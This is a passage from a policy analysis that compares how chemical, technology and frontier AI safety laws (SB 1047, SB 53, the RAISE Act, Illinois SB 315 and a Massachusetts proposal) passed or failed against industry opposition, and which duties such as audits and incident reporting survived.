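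Later official reviews put the costs of registration in the low billions of euros, much closer to the Commission's estimate than to the German study's worst case. The gap doesn't prove that the forecasters were dishonest, because they were assessing an earlier, more expensive plan, and their warnings helped reduce its cost. Still, this case and Dow's estimate in the 1970s together give legislators good reason to get an independent review of an industry's cost figures before acting on them.

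REACH produced far more information than the 1976 US law. By the last major registration deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. Rothschild says the European approach "has had much greater success". But German authorities found that about a third of the files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals didn't meet the requirements. Making companies supply the evidence saves regulators a lot of work, but someone still has to check it, and the same would be true of the safety frameworks that AI developers write under SB 53.

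### Flame retardants and the California standard

The chemical industry spent years defending a 1975 California rule, Technical Bulletin 117, that required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Adding flame retardants to the foam was the cheapest way to pass, though the rule didn't mention chemicals. Manufacturers didn't want to make separate sofas for California, so the chemicals ended up in homes across the country. Researchers later linked some of them to cancer, hormone disruption and problems in children's development, and found that the small amounts in furniture did little to slow real fires.

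Starting in 2007, Mark Leno, a state legislator, introduced several bills to ban some of the chemicals or change the flammability rule. Opponents defeated them, often in committee. Environmental Health News reported in 2011 that the makers of the chemicals and their allies had spent at least $23 million on lobbying and campaign donations in the state since 2007, a total that includes their work on other bills.

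They also had a more sympathetic public face, a group called Citizens for Fire Safety that presented itself as a coalition of people concerned about fires. A well-known burn surgeon testified on its side that babies had died in fires on furniture without flame retardants. In May 2012, the Chicago Tribune reported that these babies didn't exist and showed that the group's only members were the three largest makers of flame retardants.

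The following month, Governor Jerry Brown told the state agency in charge of the standard to rewrite it. The new version, which took effect in 2014, tests whether a smoldering cigarette will set the furniture alight, and manufacturers can meet it without adding chemicals to the foam. One of the chemical makers sued to stop the change and lost.

The agency didn't need the legislature's approval, so opponents couldn't stop the new standard in the committees where they had been winning. This was possible only because an earlier law had let an agency write the standard. The Tribune's investigation probably explains much of the timing. But furniture manufacturers were tired of the old rule, and many firefighters were worried about breathing toxic smoke, so neither business nor fire safety groups were united behind the chemical makers.

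Legislation became easier afterward. In 2014, California required labels disclosing whether furniture contained flame retardants, and in 2018 it banned most of them from furniture, mattresses and many children's products. By then, companies had shown they could make ordinary sofas without the chemicals. Congress adopted the state's new flammability test as the national standard in 2020.

### When a producer changes sides

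DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the company spent the next decade resisting most limits on them. In 1986, it dropped its opposition and announced support for an international cap. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the following year, and in 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

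DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs, but they cost more, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. International limits would hold competitors to the same rules and create a market for the substitutes, so DuPont could profit from investing in them. New evidence of ozone loss and the threat of stricter American rules also influenced DuPont's decision to support limits.

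An AI developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities is in a partly similar position, because a law requiring such tests would cost it little and also apply to its rivals. This applies less to liability or limits on release, which might be expensive even for a careful developer.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What opponents wanted | What changed before passage | What supporters gave up | Did it work? |
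|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, 1976 | No law, or a selective one | Contamination scandals, union support, an election | Tests of existing chemicals; the burden of proof | Poorly |
| US reform, 2016 | Preemption of state laws | States passed their own restrictions | Some state powers | Partly; depends on the administration |
| REACH, 2006 | Lower costs and fewer tests | The Commission cut the plan's costs | Polymers, some test data, mandatory substitution | Better data, but many poor files |
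| California flame retardants, 2013 | To keep the old flame test | Press exposure; the governor used an agency | An outright ban, until 2018 | Yes, for furniture |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No strict limits on CFCs | Evidence of ozone loss; a market for substitutes | A full phase-out at first | Yes |

In each of these cases, either some companies broke away from the rest of the industry, as the furniture makers did, or supporters made large concessions before they won. The 1976 act and REACH each took more than five years from the first official plan, and California took about six years after Leno's first bill to replace its flammability standard. By comparison, only one year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53.

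However, these cases are probably famous because the laws passed. Bills that failed may have had just as many scandals, allies and concessions behind them. Anyone studying the bill that became the 1976 act in 1975 would have counted it as a failure and might have argued convincingly that the industry was too strong.

A recent California bill, SB 682, had many of the same advantages and still failed. It would have banned added PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, from cookware, cleaning products, dental floss, food packaging, children's products and ski wax. Some PFAS have contaminated drinking water around the world, and lawsuits over them have cost manufacturers billions of dollars. Shops already sold steel, cast-iron and ceramic pans, so substitutes were easy to find. Minnesota's ban on PFAS in cookware had taken effect at the start of 2025.

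Cookware makers fought the bill, and several celebrity chefs argued that nonstick pans were safe and useful. The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. He was concerned that the cookware bill would make affordable cookware harder to find. Ordinary voters could understand the opponents' objection, whereas few would notice any effect of SB 53 on what they buy.

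Disclosure rules can also fail, though they usually attract less opposition than bans. The Trump administration delayed the deadline for manufacturers to report on PFAS to EPA, and in August 2026 the US Senate rejected a Democratic measure to move it earlier. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the measure (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

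## When did technology laws pass over industry opposition?

The best-known chemical cases are mostly successes, but technology policy also has many well-documented failures. The cases below are prominent rather than randomly sampled, so they are better for testing simple explanations than for estimating how often bills pass.

| Case | Who controlled the calendar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | Nobody; a ballot deadline forced a vote | Enacted with a limited right to sue |
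| New York right to repair, 2022 | The governor, once both chambers had voted | Enacted, but narrowed at signature |
| California right to repair, 2023 | Legislative committees | Enacted after years of failed bills |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2022 | The Senate majority leader | No floor vote |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | The House speaker | No floor vote |
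| Kids Online Safety Act, since 2022 | House leaders in 2024, leaders of both chambers in 2026 | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
| California AB 2013 (training data), 2024 | Legislative committees | Enacted after several rounds of narrowing |
| Virginia privacy law, 2021 | Legislative leaders, in a short session | Enacted in a form that industry helped write |

### How a ballot initiative changed the bargaining

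In 2017, California legislators considered AB 375, a bill to put privacy duties on internet providers. The California Chamber of Commerce (2017) opposed it in a joint letter with TechNet, Verizon, Sprint and many local chambers of commerce, and the bill stalled. In June 2018, a much broader privacy bill with the same number passed both houses with no votes against it.

The main difference was a ballot initiative. Californians can put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, drafted one with two friends, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney. It would have let people find out what companies knew about them and stop the sale of their data. They could also have sued for $1,000 per violation, according to *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.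 If a company mishandled the data of a million people, the claims could have reached $1 billion.

The three friends filed the initiative in November 2017. They needed 366,000 signatures and collected 629,000, according to Mactaggart's *CCPA Presentation to Senate Judiciary Committee* (2019). Ten companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and AT&T, backed a committee to fight it. IAPP reported that the committee raised more than $2 million, while CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* says the industry spent $1 million, and both sums are small for a California ballot campaign.

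In March 2018, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Collecting signatures then became easy for Arney, and Facebook stopped donating to the opposition, according to a New York Times Magazine article reproduced by MacSurfer.

Negotiations began in April. State Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau, who had sponsored the 2017 bill, started from the initiative's text. They asked companies what they would change, what they could accept and what would make them leave the talks. The legislators sent drafts to Mactaggart, and he and his lawyer marked what they would agree to. He didn't negotiate with the companies himself.

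Companies told Mactaggart that they could accept most of the initiative but hated the right to sue. The final bill limited that right to data breaches and left enforcement of everything else to the state attorney general. It also defined the sale of data more narrowly than the initiative, which had covered sharing data for another company's commercial purposes. Ross thought this mattered because most companies share data rather than sell it.

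The Associated Press (2018) reported the deal on June 21. The initiative became eligible for the ballot on June 25, and its sponsors had until June 28 to withdraw it, according to the California Secretary of State (2018). On June 28, the Assembly passed the bill 73–0, the Senate passed it 36–0, and the governor signed it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why companies stopped fighting. Suppose the initiative would cost an industry $1 billion, has a 60% chance of passing, and would take $50 million to oppose. Refusing to negotiate then has an expected cost of 0.6 × $1 billion + $50 million, or $650 million, so a compromise bill that costs $400 million is cheaper. If there were no initiative and the same bill had a 10% chance of passing, fighting it would have an expected cost of only $40 million plus the cost of lobbying. An outside threat can therefore make companies accept a bill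 they would otherwise try to kill.

Legislators had their own reason to hurry, because they can amend their own laws far more easily than laws that voters enact. CapRadio's *How one California voter conquered the trillion dollar tech industry* (2018) reported that Republican Assemblymember Jay Obernolte preferred passing a flawed bill to letting voters decide on a poorly drafted measure. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor who advised on the initiative, told IAPP that leaders had promised to fix the bill later, so members with doubts could vote yes while saying it needed work.

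The sponsors lost their leverage when they agreed to withdraw the initiative. Ross opposed withdrawing it, but Mactaggart and Arney outvoted her. By August, more than 30 industry groups had asked for "immediate" changes to the new law, and lobbying over it continued through 2019. Mactaggart then showed the industry that he could still go to the ballot. In 2020, voters approved his Proposition 24, which created a privacy agency and allowed the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose.

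The comparison between 2017 and 2018 is unusually good evidence because the sponsor and most of the legislators were the same. But the 2018 bill covered far more companies, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had changed public opinion. Public anger alone probably wasn't enough, though, since Congress passed no comparable law after the scandal.

### Right to repair, after years of failed bills

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent repair shops. Apple, TechNet and other opponents argued that amateur repairs could injure people, weaken security and expose trade secrets. The Federal Trade Commission told Congress in 2021 that it had found "scant evidence" for most of the manufacturers' reasons. More than two dozen states considered such bills that year, and none passed one for consumer electronics.

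New York's legislature passed a technology bill over industry opposition in June 2022, by 59–4 in the Senate and 145–1 in the Assembly. Opponents then appealed to Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session, and Hochul used the same approach with the RAISE Act in 2025.

She signed the repair bill at the end of December 2022, after obtaining several changes:

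- It would cover only devices first sold from July 2023, so it would not help people repair the phones they already owned.
- It would exclude equipment sold only to businesses or governments.
- Manufacturers could sell some parts as larger assemblies instead of individual components, which can make a repair more expensive.
- They would not have to supply passwords or other means of getting around security locks.

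Hochul said the changes would prevent injuries and protect security. The news site Grist later reported that several of them closely matched edits TechNet had sent to her office. The bill had passed with enough votes to override a veto, but New York's legislature rarely overrides vetoes, and the sponsors accepted a weaker law rather than go another year without one.

In California, Susan Talamantes Eggman introduced her first right-to-repair bill in 2018. That bill and her later attempts failed, including one that a Senate committee stopped in 2022. Her next bill, SB 244, passed the Senate 38–0 in May 2023. Apple, which had fought earlier bills, wrote in support of it that August.

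By the time Apple wrote in support of SB 244, the change would cost it little. The company had been selling parts and manuals to American customers since 2022, and New York and Minnesota had already passed repair laws. Apple also made clear in its letter that its support depended on the bill's protections for security features and intellectual property. SB 244 became law in October. It requires manufacturers to support repairs for seven years on products that cost $100 or more, and is stronger than New York's law in some ways.

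Apple's letter probably made the governor more likely to sign, but it can't explain the Senate's unanimous vote three months earlier. The company may have changed sides partly because it expected the bill to pass. Its support for the right to repair was also limited. In 2024, Apple opposed an Oregon bill banning "parts pairing", in which software limits how a device works with a replacement part the manufacturer hasn't approved. Oregon enacted the ban anyway.

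### Bills that congressional leaders kept from a vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over competitors' products. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022, with votes from both parties. The Justice Department endorsed it, and so did Yelp, Spotify and other companies that depend on the big platforms. Tech companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against it, and the chief executives of Apple and Google personally contacted senators.

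Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never scheduled a vote, so it is unknown whether the bill had the 60 votes it needed. Schumer doubted that it did, while its sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, insisted that it did. In December 2022, Congress passed two much smaller antitrust measures as part of a spending package, but not this one.

Industry opposition does less to explain why federal privacy bills failed. Mactaggart had turned to the ballot partly to get around the interests that blocked President Obama's privacy bill, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Picking Up the Mop*. But by 2022, many companies wanted a federal law because it could replace a growing number of state laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. The two members who voted against it were California Democrats who objected that it would preempt their state's law. Speaker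 Nancy Pelosi, also from California, raised the same concern and didn't bring the bill to the floor.

A second attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024. Republican House leaders opposed it, and the committee canceled its vote shortly before the meeting. Civil rights groups had already turned against the bill after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The sponsors needed but never found terms that industry, both parties and the states with existing laws could all accept.

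The Kids Online Safety Act has had broader support than either of these. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in 2022. Its most important provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to stop their design features from harming children. In July 2024, the Senate passed it 91–3 as part of a larger bill, but House leaders didn't hold a floor vote. Tech companies lobbied against it, but civil liberties groups also opposed it because they feared that platforms would censor lawful speech, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to industry.

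In June 2026, the House passed its own package of child safety bills 267–117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House's version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

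The two chambers still had no agreement in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In mid-November, senators hoped to add online safety provisions to the defense bill, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so attaching a measure to it can get around leaders who won't schedule a separate vote.

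Supporters in the Senate could probably have passed a law already by accepting the House's text. That law would have met the first test of survival, enactment, but failed the second because it would have lacked the bill's most important provision, the duty of care. The supporters held out, so opponents have so far kept the duty of care out of law without having to defeat the bill in a vote.

### Lobbying to kill a bill and lobbying to reshape it

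Opponents can try to stop a bill or change what it requires, and research on electronic waste suggests that changing it may work better. Conley's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* compares two groups of television manufacturers that faced state recycling laws between 2004 and 2013. Companies that still made televisions generally tried to kill the bills. Companies that had stopped making them offered to support the bills if legislators divided recycling costs by current share of television sales. A company that no longer sold televisions would then owe little or nothing, no matter how many of its old sets were recycled.

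Legislators introduced these bills in 25 states, and 20 of them passed one. Thirteen of those laws (65%) used the market-share formula. The companies trying to block the bills got what they wanted in at most five states, while the companies trying to reshape them got their preferred formula in 13.

The difference in strategy may not have caused the difference in results. Legislators may have liked the market-share formula because it is easier to administer than sorting old televisions by brand. The companies also wanted to shift costs onto their competitors, which doesn't necessarily weaken a law. Reducing an industry's total burden could be harder, because a bill's supporters have more reason to resist.

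California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about the data they use to train their systems, shows how opponents can reduce a law's burden. TechNet, an industry group, had named the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, its legislator of the year in 2017. But TechNet and nearly every other group that lobbied for major tech companies opposed this bill, according to KQED. Committee analyses and later research document how the bill changed.

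| Stage in 2024 | What developers would have to publish | Which systems the bill covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 text | A description of each dataset | AI in general, except security tools |
| After the April 30 hearing | A "high-level summary" of the datasets together | AI in general, under a new definition |
| June 17 text | The number of data points only in general ranges | New exemptions for aircraft and national defense |
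| August 19 text | Still a summary | Only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content |

The first change addressed a complaint about trade secrets. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) accepted that rivals might work out a developer's exact data by combining many detailed descriptions. Opponents also wanted to limit the bill to high-risk AI, exempt existing systems and rule out private lawsuits, but the committee called the bill's requirements "modest" and suggested only a narrow exemption for older systems.

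By June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) listed 11 opponents, up from nine in April, and their coalition still wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems. The coalition didn't get that limit, but the August text left out AI that only makes predictions or recommendations, such as software that scores job applicants. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill largely because of AI's use in hiring and evaluating workers.

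*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that early changes to the bill added disclosures about personal information and how developers had modified their data. So some of the later cuts narrowed duties that weren't in the bill as introduced.

The California Assembly first passed AB 2013 by 56–8. After the final changes, the Assembly approved it 75–0 and the Senate passed it 38–0, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. The concessions may have won over the eight opponents, but the bill already had far more votes than it needed. They would have mattered more if they persuaded Governor Newsom to sign the bill, which he did the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Nobody knows whether he would have signed the April version.

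The law took effect in January 2026, and companies can comply with very little effort. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google posted short, general statements and Anthropic gave more detail, but concluded that none of the statements was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The law also has no enforcement provisions of its own.

Diluting a law doesn't necessarily make it safe. xAI sued to block this one, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

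Industry can have even more influence by supplying the first draft. Virginia enacted a privacy law in March 2021, less than two months after its legislative session began. Reuters later reported that the Senate sponsor had worked from a draft from an Amazon lobbyist. The law lets people see and delete their data but doesn't let them sue, and it originally gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could act. Several other states then used it as a model. As with SB 53, the largest concessions came before the bill was introduced.

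Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are well placed to shape rules written for their own industry, so he prefers to rely on older, general laws against fraud and other harms. Virginia fits this argument well, but right to repair does not. Manufacturers fought those laws for years and still had to accept new duties, which shows that companies can shape a law and still get one they would not have chosen.

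### What recurs, and what doesn't fit

Companies have a reason to negotiate when they face a credible threat of something worse. The ballot initiative was such a threat in California, as state bans were for chemical manufacturers. Although state privacy laws posed a similar threat to companies that operate nationwide, Congress didn't pass a federal law. The threat made many companies want a deal, but Californians had no reason to trade their own law for a weaker one.

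Splits among companies are harder to interpret. An endorsement is more persuasive when it comes from a company that the law would bind, as when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. Apple's support for California's repair bill undercut the claim that manufacturers couldn't comply. Support from Yelp and Spotify helped the antitrust bill much less, probably because the two companies stood to benefit from regulation of their rivals.

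Opposition also tends to be weaker when companies have a cheap way to comply, as Apple did once it was selling parts. Electronic waste is an exception, because 20 states passed recycling laws even though companies that still made televisions expected the laws to cut into their profits and generally opposed them. But AB 2013 suggests that a duty can be cheap to meet precisely because it requires very little.

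Public attention helped Mactaggart collect signatures and made companies reluctant to campaign openly against privacy. The Kids Online Safety Act has had at least as much attention, including years of campaigning by parents whose children died after being harmed online, but it wasn't law in mid-November 2026. Mactaggart's supporters could take their proposal to voters if legislators did nothing, but the parents can't because there are no federal ballot initiatives.

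Eggman's success suggests that having a sponsor who returns each year helps. Each new attempt gives companies time to adapt and other states a chance to go first. But Reuven Carlyle, a state senator in Washington, sponsored a broad privacy bill every year from 2019 to 2022 without getting it enacted. It passed the Senate more than once, with support from Microsoft, but many House members wanted people to be able to sue companies that violated it. In 2023, after Carlyle had left the legislature, Washington enacted a narrower law on health data that included a right to sue.

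## What happened to the frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts?

Four frontier AI safety bills have reached a governor, all after passing their legislatures by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to weaken it. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, which still included yearly outside audits. The Massachusetts Senate passed a fifth proposal that month, which would have independent evaluators test AI models about every four months. The House had not agreed to it by early December.

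In these states, opponents had more success with governors than with committee chairs, partly because the four bills exclude any that a chair shelved before it could reach a governor. Michigan's frontier AI bill, for example, has not become law.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–15 in August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next morning (CalMatters, 2024). The bill covered companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. It would have required them to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing severe harm, which Fortune (2024) described as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage. They would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed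 by Silicon Valley*, 2024), provide a signed statement of compliance and protect whistleblowers (CIO Dive).

State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor, made large concessions that August. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited most lawsuits to cases where a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Even then, The American Prospect reported, the state could sue only if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice. Many of the changes addressed complaints from Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly vote.

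The other large developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, still opposed the bill after the concessions, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. Both investment firms hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill on August 15, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day.

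The American Prospect also examined the 20 largest career donors to each of the three Silicon Valley members who signed the letter. Leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees had given the three a total of $2.7 million. This isn't good evidence that donations led to the letter, because members of Congress often defend companies in their districts even without donations.

In the summer of 2024, a forum post titled *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?* suggested several reasons opponents hadn't stopped the bill yet, including that the industry had noticed it late, that Wiener was good at building alliances, and that the bill's duties were fairly light. The first reason is only partly right. The California Chamber of Commerce was fighting the bill by April, although OpenAI and the members of Congress didn't come out against it until August.

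In the veto message, Newsom objected to using a model's cost and computing power to decide which developers to regulate. He wanted rules based on a system's actual risks, including where people use it and for what. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a computing threshold that excludes smaller models, so his stated objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

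### How SB 53 gained and lost duties

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Reuel, Spence et al., 2025) set out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had asked for after the veto. The group supported public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on developers' safety claims. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

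Wiener then added the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. In the last weeks of the session, the Assembly removed the requirement for outside audits that one of its committees had added. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer pointed out that without audits, the state would catch a developer breaking its own safety promises only if someone inside the company spoke up.

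*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. That is plausible, since business groups sought amendments throughout, but the public record doesn't show who asked for the audits to be removed.

The opponents' arguments also changed with the bill. In 2024, they warned that SB 1047's liability provisions would crush startups. By September 2025, according to Transformer, they were complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's office. Some of SB 1047's critics did not object to SB 53. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had argued against SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 could be worth passing even though it wouldn't calm most people's fears about AI.

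Andreessen Horowitz's continued opposition was more public. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article the firm published that month, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should set rules for the AI market as a whole, and that states should only pursue people who use AI to cause harm within their borders. They argued that the California and New York proposals risked violating the Constitution by imposing costs on other states that far outweighed any local benefit.

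Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, months after the Senate had first passed it 37–0. Newsom signed it on September 29, saying it struck the right balance between protecting the public and letting California's AI industry continue to grow. Complying would not require much new work from most large developers, since much of the law, as the think tank Brookings observed, turns practices that major companies already claim to follow into legal duties.

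### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped it with SB 53 and the Michigan bill as part of a shift from liability toward transparency after SB 1047. But the version passed in June still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

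Hochul didn't act on the bill for six months, while trade groups and investors lobbied against it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, warned that the California and New York measures would push innovation elsewhere. In December, Hochul reportedly proposed replacing almost the entire text with SB 53's. The sponsors held on to some of their bill in the final agreement:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.
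- A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the law, and developers pay for it.
- The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is gone.
- The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature had approved.

Hochul said the law built on California's and gave two leading technology states a common standard while the federal government failed to act.

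Most of the evidence suggests that New York considered requiring audits and dropped the idea, but accounts conflict. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature initially passed an audit requirement, which disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. CCIA's comparison of the two states' bills lists audits in neither. Dougherty reported that the New York law requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, but the law firm Latham & Watkins says the law has nothing equivalent to the Illinois audit.

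The RAISE Act passed the first test of survival, enactment, but did poorly on the second. Its ban on dangerous releases was the only provision that could have stopped a developer from doing something it wanted to do.

### Illinois keeps its audits

Illinois' SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. In May 2026, senators replaced its entire text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the first of four floor amendments listed by Digital Policy Alert. Reusing an old bill lets sponsors skip some of the early steps where a new bill could stall. The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, according to WAND, a local television station. All five opponents were Republicans, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists a Republican, Susan Rezin, among the sponsors. The House passed the bill 110–0 the following week, Capitol News Illinois reported.

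Opponents had already seen most of SB 315's content in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, which had the same title and many of the same duties. SB 3312 went back to a holding committee the day after the Senate passed SB 315. A count of failed bills would include SB 3312, even though its main ideas became law.

A rival proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, stalled the same day. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by accepting European safety rules or making an agreement with a government agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a very similar arrangement in August 2025, but that doesn't show the company was behind the Illinois bill.

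The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework and met the law's disclosure rules. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises or forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

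The technology trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, was still asking legislators to reject it on the morning of the House vote.

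The NYU Stern Center found this objection weak, because auditors have until 2028 to prepare and only have to compare a company's conduct with its own framework. But it is hard to check conduct against a vague framework. The center quotes one developer's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which would be true whether or not the developer ever asked anyone.

Pritzker said he was acting because Congress and the president would not, and blamed the influence of special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. He also argued that safeguards could benefit both industry and the public. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market, which would make it expensive for a developer to avoid all three.

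### Massachusetts proposes independent evaluations

The Massachusetts proposal would go further than Illinois. At least once every 120 days, large developers would have to let outside experts assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that these experts would judge the danger themselves instead of relying on the developer's guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop development. The proposal also includes a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois.

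Suppose a developer promises to run five tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons, runs all five and releases the model. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer had kept its promise, while a Massachusetts evaluator could report that the tests were too easy and that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts reviews. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The company argues that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. The delay would presumably be more serious if developers had to wait for a review before releasing a model. Anthropic supports the proposal and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Google sides with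 OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

A month after Ryan's article, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access inside their labs (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). These promises make it harder to argue that frequent outside evaluation is impractical. But in a voluntary arrangement, the company decides which evaluators to invite and what they may publish, and Kalkar and colleagues say there have already been tensions over publication.

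The Massachusetts proposal is one section of a large economic development bill, so its chances depend on more than AI politics. The House passed its version 148–2 on July 8 without any frontier AI provisions, the Senate passed a version with them on July 24, and six negotiators have been trying to combine the two since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One of the negotiators, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI section. He has said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

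The Massachusetts bill will die unless both chambers pass an agreed version by January 5, 2027. On December 3, the House's lead negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiations, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI safeguards. She left them out of her original economic development plan and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

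Putting the section in a larger bill could help or hurt it. The House might accept the evaluations to get the rest of the package, or Senate negotiators might give them up for something they want more.

### Which duties survived

The table shows the main duties in each bill, including those that legislators or governors removed. The details on fines, incidents and whistleblowers in the Massachusetts bill come from CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary.

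| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law) | Illinois SB 315 (law) | Massachusetts (Senate only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Proposed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Proposed |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Proposed |
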